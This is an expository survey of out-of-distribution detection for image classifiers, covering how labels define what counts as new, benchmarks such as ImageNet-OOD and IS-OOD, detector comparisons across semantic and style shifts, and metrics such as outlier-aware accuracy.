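Li and colleagues tested a real version of the cat problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. A detector based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

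This does not prove that the network had learned "animal". Ahmed and Courville point out that if only one kind of animal in the training set has fur, a classifier can rely on the fur and ignore the animal's shape. Pictures of frogs would help tell the two explanations apart.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, try to derive the line from the training classes themselves. In the simplest version of their theory, the pictures of class $i$ scatter evenly around a centre $\mu_i$, and the differences between the centres define a space:

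$$S = \operatorname{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2,\ \dots,\ \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

They prove that a fully trained linear classifier responds only to differences within $S$. Any difference at right angles to $S$ is covariate. Suppose a classifier separates dogs from vehicles using two measurements, furriness and how far the front sticks out. Dogs average 9 for furriness and vehicles average 1, but both average 5 on the second measurement because a car's bonnet sticks out like a dog's muzzle. The class centres differ only in furriness, so the classifier ignores the second measurement. A cat with values of 9 and 2 therefore gets the same logits as an average dog. Adding a class for cats would bring the second measurement into $S$.

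With $k$ classes, $S$ has at most $k - 1$ dimensions, so a classifier with more labels can generally detect more differences. Long and colleagues conclude that an unseen dog breed is a fair new class for a network trained on ImageNet, which has classes for many breeds, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has a single "dog" class.

The theory describes what a classifier responds to, which may not be what it should respond to. If the training cows stand on grass and the horses on sand, the two class centres differ in background as well as shape, so the definition counts the background as semantic. The conclusion about fair tests is also more useful to people who compare detectors than to people who rely on them. If a mushroom classifier's labels never required it to notice the feature that marks a deadly species, a test on that species may be unfair to the detector, but the species is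 still new and deadly.

### Overlapping labels and pictures that look alike

Even a long, detailed list of classes can contain overlaps. Many test sets take their known classes from the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and their new ones from the full collection of about 21,000. The full collection includes "frozen dessert", and one of the 1,000 known classes is "ice cream". A picture labelled "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream, and a detector that correctly accepts it as known is then marked wrong. Yang and colleagues found similar overlaps in existing test sets, such as "pastry dough" as a new class when "dough" was already known.

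In other cases, pictures of different classes look the same. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin unless they can compare their sizes side by side. Nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a known class.

Test sets often label pictures as new when they contain an object from a known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found this error in more than half of the supposedly new pictures in some test sets. Older tests made a cruder error, one that does not depend on how the classes are defined. According to *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they treated a whole second dataset as out-of-distribution, so a detector had to separate the dogs in CIFAR from the dogs in ImageNet.

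### The most general decision boundary

Yang and colleagues keep only classes that would be new under even the broadest reading of the labels. Using WordNet's tree of concepts, they first remove the known classes and everything directly above or below them, including "frozen dessert". Then they find the lowest concept that covers each pair of known classes, and widen each known class until it lies one level below such a shared concept.

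In a small concept tree, "object" might divide into "living thing" and "artefact". If a classifier recognises only dogs and vehicles, their shared concept is "object", so "dog" widens to "living thing" and "vehicle" to "artefact". Cats, oak trees and chairs then fall inside known classes and are excluded from the test set, which leaves almost nothing to test. If the classifier also has a class for cats, "dog" can widen only to "canine", because the next step up would include cats. Wolves are still excluded, but bears can stay. The method is therefore much more useful with 1,000 classes than with two.

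The tree cannot identify lookalikes, so people had to check for them. Comparing all 5,074 candidates with the 1,000 known classes would have meant over five million pairs. Yang and colleagues compared a candidate with a known class only if the two share a direct parent, as oven and microwave do, which left 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours selecting classes and six more reviewing pictures. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes. They used it to study whether detectors respond to new classes or to changes in appearance.

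Removing the cat from the test does not settle whether it is a new class or show which boundary the classifier learned. A good score on the resulting test is also poor evidence that a detector will work on close cases, such as an unseen species of bird, where it may be needed most.

The result also depends on the WordNet tree, which was not designed for pictures. Santurkar and colleagues point out that it organises the meanings of words. It groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", and its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats, so moving up one level can be a small change in one place and a large one in another. They rearranged the tree by hand for their own test. Yang and colleagues found that WordNet does not place cattle under "herbivore", and decided to exclude everything listed under "organism", although "nurse" and "beekeeper" are still on the final list.

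### Degrees of shift

The group that proposed the semantic difference space had earlier suggested giving up the yes-or-no question. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare that question to the sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand still seems to be a heap after losing any one grain, yet is gone after losing enough of them. They propose instead to measure how far a picture lies from the training pictures in meaning and, separately, in style.

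Their measure starts from CLIP's lists of numbers for pictures and texts. They multiply each list $f$, of length $l$, by a matrix $W$ and cut the result in half:

$$f_{\text{sem}} = (fW)[1 : l/2], \qquad f_{\text{cov}} = (fW)[l/2 + 1 : l]$$

$W$ is trained on texts, because it is easy to change one part of a text and leave the rest alone. A training example might be "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a teapot". In the first half of the list, training pulls the sketch of the dog towards the photo of the dog and pushes the teapot away. In the second half, it does the reverse. Since CLIP matches texts with pictures, the same $W$ should also divide the features of pictures.

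The semantic shift of a test picture is then its distance in the first half from the nearest training picture:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{train}} \text{dist}(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}})$$

The covariate shift $D_{\text{cov}}$ uses the second half in the same way. In practice, the calculation uses the tenth-nearest training picture, so that a single odd one cannot determine the result.

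The division works fairly well. Using only the semantic half, CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, compared with 70.1% using the full list. Using only the covariate half, it classified 7.3% correctly. That is still well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the covariate half contains some information about the class.

The benchmark, called IS-OOD for "incremental shift", sorts 11.6 million ImageNet pictures into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, making 64 groups. The groups vary widely in size. The group with the least shift of both kinds has 472,201 pictures, and the group with the least semantic and the most covariate shift has none. Long and colleagues therefore added a synthetic set, Syn-IS, with 5,000 pictures in every group. An image generator produced them from ImageNet labels combined with 51 styles, such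 as stained glass and papercut.

### How detectors responded to each degree

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 known classes. They fitted a straight line to each detector's AUROC across the eight levels. The table gives the slope for five of them, in points of AUROC per level.

| Detector | Real pictures: semantic | Real pictures: covariate | Generated pictures: semantic | Generated pictures: covariate |
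|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

On real pictures, most detectors gained nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest level of semantic shift. The gain was steady, with no level at which pictures suddenly became "new". Larger style changes made most detectors slightly worse, perhaps because the changes obscured the features that reveal a new object.

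Detection often improved when the style of the generated pictures changed more. Long and colleagues suggest that a style as strong as papercut is itself unfamiliar enough for a detector to flag. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from the training features, responded slightly more to changes in style than to changes in meaning. Most detectors also did better than expected on generated pictures with little semantic shift, which may be because the generator leaves traces that they pick up.

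The softmax score had an AUROC of 68.0% on the whole collection and 79.5% on the part graded as having larger semantic shifts, where fewer labels overlap. Long and colleagues present the difference as evidence of labelling problems, but more distant classes are also easier to detect, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

### What a benchmark has to state

A graded scale still depends on earlier decisions about what to measure. Long and colleagues acknowledge that beach and snow, which are backgrounds in many datasets, are labels in the full ImageNet collection. They count such backgrounds as semantic and limit covariate shift to style, lighting and alterations of the image. They also use CLIP as a "referee", assuming it has trained on enough pictures to judge them all.

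The scale also doesn't depend on what the classifier's labels mean, because the distance formula uses the training pictures but not their labels. Relabeling every dog picture "animal" would leave the cat's score unchanged, but it would change the right answer from "reject" to "accept".

To see how much this can affect a result, suppose a detector for a classifier trained on poodles and trucks scores a poodle 0.90, a dalmatian 0.80, a cat 0.75, a truck 0.70 and a teapot 0.20.

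| Meaning of the first label | Familiar | New | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Poodle" | Poodle, truck | Dalmatian, cat, teapot | 67% |
| "Dog" | Poodle, dalmatian, truck | Cat, teapot | 83% |
| "Animal" | Poodle, dalmatian, cat, truck | Teapot | 100% |

The detector, pictures and scores are the same in every row, so an AUROC means little until the benchmark's designers state how broad each label is and what the system is for. If a car only has to brake for animals, for instance, it still brakes correctly when it calls the cat a dog.

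The teapot is new in all three rows, and another poodle would be familiar in all three. These cases are clear despite the disagreement about the cat, just as a single grain is clearly not a heap despite the paradox of the heap.

I think the comparison with a heap fits only some of the hard cases. The cat is not a borderline dog, and its status becomes clear once somebody defines the label. A liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, is a borderline case for a classifier of those two animals, and Ahmed and Courville suggest that the right output is 50% for each. The viola is definitely not a violin, but no definition or scale will help a recogniser that has only a photograph with no clue to the instrument's size.

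## Whether a recogniser can tell a new class from a changed appearance

A detector may reject even the teapot only because of the picture's style, just as it might reject the ink drawing of the zebra because of the ink. Most early tests could not reveal this fault because they took the known classes from one dataset and the new ones from another.

### High scores from style alone

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that a detector can pass such a test with very little information about which shapes are in a picture. Their network learns handwritten digits, and the new classes are letters, clothes, textures, scenes and everyday objects from other collections. They built a detector from the network's first layer, which responds to simple features such as edges. The detector uses only the mean and standard deviation of each filter's responses across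 the picture, and these numbers describe style.

This detector had an AUROC of 99.8% on the letters and at least 99.9% on every other collection. The softmax score, which depends on what the network learned about digits, reached only 88.8% on the letters. A near-perfect result on this test is therefore no evidence that a detector responds to new classes.

### New classes in a familiar style

ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 images in 637 new classes, removes most of this difference in style because its images come from the same collection as those of the known classes. Yang and colleagues used it to test nine detectors on 13 networks trained on ImageNet, and compared the results with those on OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set of new classes from a different photograph collection. They also tested whether the detectors could tell the new classes from the renditions in ImageNet-R, which they counted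 as familiar because their classes are known.

The table gives the average AUROC over the 13 networks. Three of the detectors have not appeared earlier in this report. Max-Cosine uses only the direction of a picture's features, not their strength. ViM combines features with logits, and ASH-B discards most of the features before computing a score.

| Detector | ImageNet photographs against OpenImage-O | ImageNet photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD |
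|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Negative energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat the softmax score by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it did slightly worse than softmax, and no detector beat softmax by more than 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues examined the pictures on which the scores disagreed most and found that ASH-B tended to reject pictures that look like text, while ViM tended to reject pictures that look like textures. OpenImage-O seems to contain more such pictures, which would explain why both detectors lost their advantage on ImageNet-OOD.

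Every detector is below 50% in the last column, which means that when it is given a painting of a known animal and an ordinary photograph of an unknown object, it usually ranks the photograph as more familiar. All nine are also below 50% with sketches of known classes. With the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C, five are slightly above 50%, and the softmax score is the highest at 55.5%.

A defender of these detectors could point out that networks misname most renditions, so low scores for them are often deserved. Yang and colleagues checked this by counting only pictures that the network had named correctly. They set each threshold to reject 75% of the new-class pictures and measured how many correct answers it would discard:

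| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18% | 42% | 54% |
| Maximum logit | 18% | 59% | 66% |
| Negative energy | 19% | 61% | 67% |
| ViM | 22% | 69% | 85% |

Misnamed pictures therefore cannot be the whole explanation. On ordinary photographs, the maximum logit discards no more correct answers than softmax does, but it discards many more when the style changes or the picture is damaged.

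### Matched distances, an ostrich and untrained networks

Renditions might also get low scores because they look less like the training pictures than the new classes do. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues measured each picture's distance from the nearest ImageNet picture, using features from a separate network trained without labels on a different photograph collection. They then divided the renditions and the new-class pictures by distance into 100 groups each, and calculated how well a detector separated each group from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

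Detection improved with distance for both kinds of picture, but at similar distances the newer detectors were better at flagging renditions than new classes. Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of groups and compared the lines' starting points. For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for the starting AUROC was 85.0–87.4% for renditions and 75.5–77.9% for new classes. The two intervals also did not overlap for ViM or ReAct, but they did for softmax.

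The result depends on how the separate network measures distance. If its features are more sensitive to the object than to the drawing style, a rendition and a photograph of a new class may differ in how unusual they look even when their measured distances are the same.

In a simpler example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an ostrich correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and softmax and three newer detectors all scored it higher than 99% of the new-class pictures in ImageNet-OOD. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, and the softmax score was still higher than for 95% of the new-class pictures. The energy score was now higher than for only 84% of them, and the ViM and ReAct scores were higher than for about 61%. The scores fell even though neither the correct label nor the network's prediction had changed, but one picture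 can't show how common such drops are.

In the last experiment, Yang and colleagues tested seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so every AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROCs were about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors consistently flagged badly blurred photographs and accepted very noisy ones. Blur weakens contrast and noise adds it, so the scores may partly reflect how strongly any network responds to a picture, whatever it has learned.

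This bias does not explain the results on renditions. The untrained networks tended to rate renditions as more familiar than ordinary photographs, while trained networks tend to rate them as less familiar. Training must therefore have produced the tendency to flag renditions as unfamiliar.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a ResNet-50 and a different set of new classes. Replacing softmax with the maximum logit raised the AUROC for flagging renditions from 80.5% to 86.7%, but raised it only from 80.2% to 80.3% for the easier new ImageNet classes. Long and colleagues found a weak response to style with real pictures, but this need not conflict with these results, because their pictures all came from ImageNet, where styles differ much less than a photograph does from a tattoo.

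### Why the maximum logit wins one test and loses another

On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit scores 0.7 points higher than softmax at finding new classes, but 2.8 points lower (84.1% against 86.9%) when the task is to reject every wrong answer. This seems odd at first, because any answer the recogniser gives for a new-class picture is wrong.

Yang and colleagues explain it by separating the familiar pictures that the network names correctly from those it misnames. If $c$ is the network's accuracy on familiar pictures, the AUROC for new classes is

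$$\text{AUROC} = c\,A_{\text{right}} + (1 - c)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is the probability that a correctly named familiar picture outscores a new-class one, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same probability for a misnamed familiar picture. They measured both, along with a third comparison that matters only for catching errors:

| Comparison | Softmax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
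| Correctly named familiar picture outscores new class | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Misnamed familiar picture outscores new class | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correctly named familiar picture outscores misnamed one | 86.4% | 77.7% |

If a network is right 78% of the time, the first row lowers the maximum logit's AUROC by about half a point and the second raises it by about one and a half. All of its advantage therefore comes from giving higher scores to familiar pictures that the network misclassifies. The earlier horse half hidden behind a cow is one such picture if the network calls it a cow.

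This slightly helps someone who wants to collect pictures of new animals, because fewer badly framed horses end up among the rejected pictures. But it lets more wrong answers pass the threshold, which is a fault for someone who relies on the label. The size of the benefit also depends on the network's accuracy, and a network that never misnamed a familiar picture would gain nothing from the second row.

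### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The user wants to know whether a picture comes from a different distribution than the training pictures. A score based on logits measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give, and a score based on features measures whether the picture's features lie far from those of the training pictures. Training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn whether a picture comes from another distribution. In an extreme case, their network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped with those for cats.

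A model of what familiar pictures look like does not solve the problem either. The quantity the user needs is

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and such a model supplies at most the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs centre on 0 and outliers on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs treats −3 and 3 as equally unusual, although 3 is far more likely to be an outlier, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model that places the familiar inputs far below zero will simply rank smaller numbers as more familiar. Its AUROC is about 92%, the best possible here. So a more accurate model of familiar data can be a worse detector.

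Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's features for pictures of both known and new classes, to find out how much information the features contain. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would have no examples of the new classes. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might extract more information from the same features.

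The features that reveal a new picture also depend on what kind of new picture it is. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector improved by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped it find the new classes in ImageNet-OOD made it worse at finding textures and wildlife. Nobody knows which directions to keep without examples of the new pictures.

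Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limitation. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither known class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

A defender could answer that a smoke alarm also responds to something other than fire and is still worth having. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score ranks about four in five pairs correctly, and the experiment with the linear classifier suggests that good features contain most of the necessary information. The earlier proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath applies to every method, so no detector can do better than chance on all possible outliers. By this argument, a user should ask how often the substitute question has the same answer as the real one. The answers agree more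 often when a network has many classes and broad training, and Li and colleagues recommend training on many classes as a partial remedy.

Some of their evidence also depends on what should count as out-of-distribution. They tested a language model that classifies one sentence as following from, contradicting or being neutral towards another. When they set thresholds on uncertainty scores to accept 95% of the familiar examples, more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, also passed. They count this as a failure, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so a robustness researcher would want the system to accept those examples.

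### Counting restyled pictures as familiar

Yang, Zhou and Liu propose to build this demand for robustness into the test. In full-spectrum detection, a detector must accept known classes in any style and reject new classes. Their digits test adds house numbers and scanned postal digits to the familiar side:

| Detector | Letters against handwritten digits | Letters against digits of all three kinds |
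|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Negative energy | 99.7% | 25.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.4% | 79.1% |
| SEM, their own score | 99.5% | 96.7% |

More than half of the familiar pictures in the new test are colour house numbers, so the last column mostly compares colour house numbers with black-and-white letters. A detector that responds to style will accept the letters and reject the house numbers.

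SEM tries to cancel the effect of style. It assumes that content and style vary independently, so that the probability of a picture's features is the probability of its content times the probability of its style. Dividing by the style part, or subtracting its logarithm, leaves the content:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Here $p(x)$ comes from the network's final features, and $p(x_n)$ comes from the same first-layer means and standard deviations that solved the older test. Suppose a house number has $\log p(x) = -12$ and $\log p(x_n) = -9$, while a letter has $-8$ and $-1$. Using $\log p(x)$ alone ranks the letter as more familiar. Subtracting $\log p(x_n)$ gives the house number $-3$ and the letter $-7$, which correctly ranks the house number as more familiar.

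The effect was largest in a medical test. The network learned to identify COVID-19 from one source of chest X-rays, and X-rays from two other sources also counted as familiar. In telling familiar X-rays from CT scans, softmax had an AUROC of 11% and SEM 99.5%. SEM did worse on images that differed more from the familiar ones, where style is a useful clue. On the original digits test, it scored 77% against textures, compared with 99% for softmax.

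When Wang and colleagues tested SEM on small benchmarks whose known and new classes had similar styles, its average AUROC was 42%. Subtracting a style score cannot help much when the styles are alike, but that alone would not explain a result below chance (50%), so the method may depend heavily on the data or on details of its set-up. First-layer statistics are also unlikely to capture a change such as a cow's move from grass to a beach, which alters the background objects as well as the colours.

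In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran full-spectrum tests at ImageNet scale. The images of familiar classes included renditions, damaged photographs and the newer photographs of ImageNetV2. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on closely related new classes, and softmax fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, a method that sorts the classes into larger groups and chooses a group as well as a class, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. The CLIP detectors that Noda and colleagues tested lost less when styles changed, though their tests used different classes.

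### Outlier-aware accuracy

Like the older tests, full-spectrum AUROC gives credit for accepting a familiar picture that the classifier misnames. Wang and colleagues therefore propose outlier-aware accuracy, which scores the label and the decision to accept or reject together:

$$\text{OAA}_i = \frac{p_i^{ci} + p_i^{co}}{|\mathcal{D}^{id}| + |\mathcal{D}^{ood}|}$$

At threshold $i$, $p_i^{ci}$ is the number of accepted pictures with the right label. The number $p_i^{co}$ counts the rejected pictures from the out-of-distribution set that the classifier would have mislabelled. The denominator is the number of test pictures. In the example below, the out-of-distribution set contains both changed pictures and new classes:

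| Picture, from highest score to lowest | Classifier's answer | OAA if the system accepts down to here |
|---|---|---|
| Cow in a field | "Cow" | 4/6 |
| Cow on a beach | "Cow" | 5/6 |
| Zebra in a field | "Horse" | 4/6 |
| Horse in fog | "Horse" | 5/6 |
| Drawing of a horse | "Cow" | 4/6 |
| Zebra in fog | "Cow" | 3/6 |

If the system accepts only the first two pictures, it scores 5/6. It gets credit for both labels and for rejecting the two zebras and the misnamed drawing, but not for rejecting the horse in fog, which the classifier had labelled correctly. If it also accepts the next two pictures, it gains credit for the horse in fog but loses credit for one zebra, so the score stays the same. Rejecting everything gives 3/6. Mean OAA, the average over all seven possible thresholds, is 67%.

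This measure scores changed pictures much as failure detection does, since rejecting one is correct only if the classifier would have misnamed it. Unlike failure detection, it gives no credit for rejecting a wrong answer on an ordinary picture.

For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, Wang and colleagues report a mean OAA of 66.1% with softmax, 65.8% with the maximum logit and 65.5% with the energy score. The maximum logit loses its advantage at flagging renditions when the measure penalises rejecting correct answers, although the differences are small. Training with Outlier Exposure on Flickr photographs lowered the mean OAA with softmax to 62.3%. The mean covers all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, such as one that rejects everything, so the OAA at a chosen threshold is more useful to someone running a system.

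### Learning prompts for both jobs

Other researchers try to train tolerance and detection together. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a network that, like CLIP, compares pictures with texts. Instead of writing the prompts by hand, the method learns one set for the known classes and another for everything else. Its score is the difference between two energies:

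$$D(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{s^{k}_{id}} - \log \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{s^{k}_{ood}}$$

Here $s^k_{id}$ is the picture's similarity to the $k$-th of $C$ prompts for known classes, and $s^k_{ood}$ is its similarity to the $k$-th of $M$ prompts for other things.

Suppose a photograph of a horse has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 with the known prompts and 0.18 and 0.16 with the other prompts, which gives a score of 0.08. If all four similarities are 0.05 lower for an ink drawing of the horse, both energies fall by 0.05 and the score stays the same. A zebra with similarities of 0.24 and 0.20 with the known prompts and 0.28 and 0.18 with the others scores −0.01. A threshold of 0.05 therefore accepts both images of the horse and rejects the zebra.

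The cancellation works only if a change of style affects both sets of prompts equally. If a learned prompt for "everything else" matches ink drawings in general, the drawing of the horse will score lower because of its style. The method therefore still depends on which outliers and styles its training covered.

### Methods that name the kind of shift

A system could also report what has changed instead of only accepting or rejecting. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) point out that the right response may be to clean up a damaged picture, discard it or retrain on it, and that one score cannot show which. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and scored several kinds of unfamiliar picture, including flipped photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits. Existing detectors separated most of these from familiar pictures, but the scores for different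 kinds overlapped heavily. Identifying the kind from the score was much less accurate than ordinary detection.

They also prove a general limit, which extends the earlier result by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. For any single score that gives many pictures the same value, there are two different shifts that leave the distribution of that score unchanged, so the score can't be used to distinguish them from each other or from no shift. For example, suppose a detector gives left-facing and right-facing cows the same distribution of scores. If one farm sends mostly pictures of left-facing cows and another sends mostly pictures of right-facing ones, the scores from both will have the same distribution as those from the training set.

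The proof does not show that fog and zebras are such a pair. It also doesn't depend much on using only one number, since many pictures can share the same list of numbers too. Longer lists make such coincidences rarer, which is a reason to use them, but they may still fail to separate the shifts that matter.

DISC, a method from Jaziri and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The model restores a picture from many levels of noise, and DISC scores the restorations with several measures of similarity and combines the scores into a list. In a model trained on butterflies, a measure of structure separates flipped or partly blacked-out pictures from ordinary ones. A measure of perceptual similarity changes more for pictures of other objects and less for the blacked-out ones, so the two measures together give different patterns for different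 kinds of shift. Jaziri and colleagues report that DISC matches or beats leading detectors at ordinary detection and can also classify the kind of shift.

However, they treat each type of damage and each outside dataset as a separate kind. A program that correctly sorts butterflies from handwritten digits may be relying on the difference in style between the two datasets, so the weakness of the early tests can return in a new form. A stricter test would present new classes and changed familiar classes in the same styles, such as ink drawings of zebras and ink drawings of horses, and check whether the program can tell which class is new.

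### Whether tolerance and detection must conflict

The earlier example of a network that ignores fog, and so cannot reveal it, suggests a conflict between the two jobs. The lost information matters most when it distinguishes a new class. Suppose engineers train a network on horses painted in every pattern, until the coat has no effect on the network's features. An animal that differed from a horse only in its stripes would then get the same score as a horse, and the AUROC for separating the two would be 50%. Jaziri and colleagues make the same point about any shift in features to which a model is invariant.

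Real zebras also have upright manes, so a network that ignored coats could still detect some of them. The conflict is complete only when the ignored attribute is the only difference between the classes.

A system can also avoid the conflict by keeping the attribute in its features but not using it to choose the label. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with birds suggest that this is possible, since changing only the last layer greatly reduced the background's influence on the label. A detector could still identify the coat from the features even if the classifier did not use it.

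If horses with painted stripes do turn up, the system can detect the stripes, but they no longer show whether the animal belongs to a new class. When a painted horse and a zebra look the same in a photograph, the system must treat them the same way and will be wrong about one of them. Because the problem lies in the pictures themselves, only another clue, such as a clear view of the mane, can resolve it.

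Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure. The method improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on changed pictures by more than 10%. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) reports that other leading detectors are also less accurate on changed pictures than the plain softmax baseline. These results do not show that lost information caused the drop in accuracy. The uncertainty learned through Outlier Exposure may spread to damaged pictures of known classes even if the features still distinguish them.

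The same work proposes decoupled uncertainty learning, a training method that treats different kinds of uncertainty separately. The work reports that this method gives the best detection results without the loss of accuracy on changed pictures. If so, the loss comes from particular training methods and can be avoided.

Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence against a general trade-off. They compared ordinary training on ImageNet with methods that alter the training pictures to make a network more robust. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs, accuracy on the full-spectrum mixture of ordinary and changed pictures, and the softmax score's AUROC for separating closely related new classes from ordinary photographs only.

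| Training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mixture | AUROC, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 54.4% | 76.0% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| DeepAugment | 76.8% | 57.8% | 76.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 74.7% | 55.4% | 75.8% |

AugMix and DeepAugment improved all three figures. The AUROC gain is the most informative, because that test contains no changed pictures, so the gain cannot come from accepting them more readily. With the ASH score, AugMix raised the AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training pictures make a network rely less on misleading details, which an unknown object may share with a known class by chance.

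Repainting the photographs worked less well. It improved accuracy on the mixture, but slightly lowered the AUROC and accuracy on ordinary photographs. On a smaller set of 200 classes, it lowered the AUROC from 83.3% to 81.0%. This would fit the argument about lost information if some of the new classes differed mainly in texture. But ordinary accuracy on those 200 classes also fell, from 86.4% to 83.4%, and less accurate networks tend to be worse detectors anyway.

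None of these tests isolates the case in the argument, because their new classes differ from the known ones in many ways at once. A direct test would compare two networks, one trained on horses with natural coats and the other on horses painted in every pattern. It would measure how well each network recognises horses in patterns it was not trained on, and how well a detector attached to each network rejects zebras, first with the mane visible and then with it hidden.
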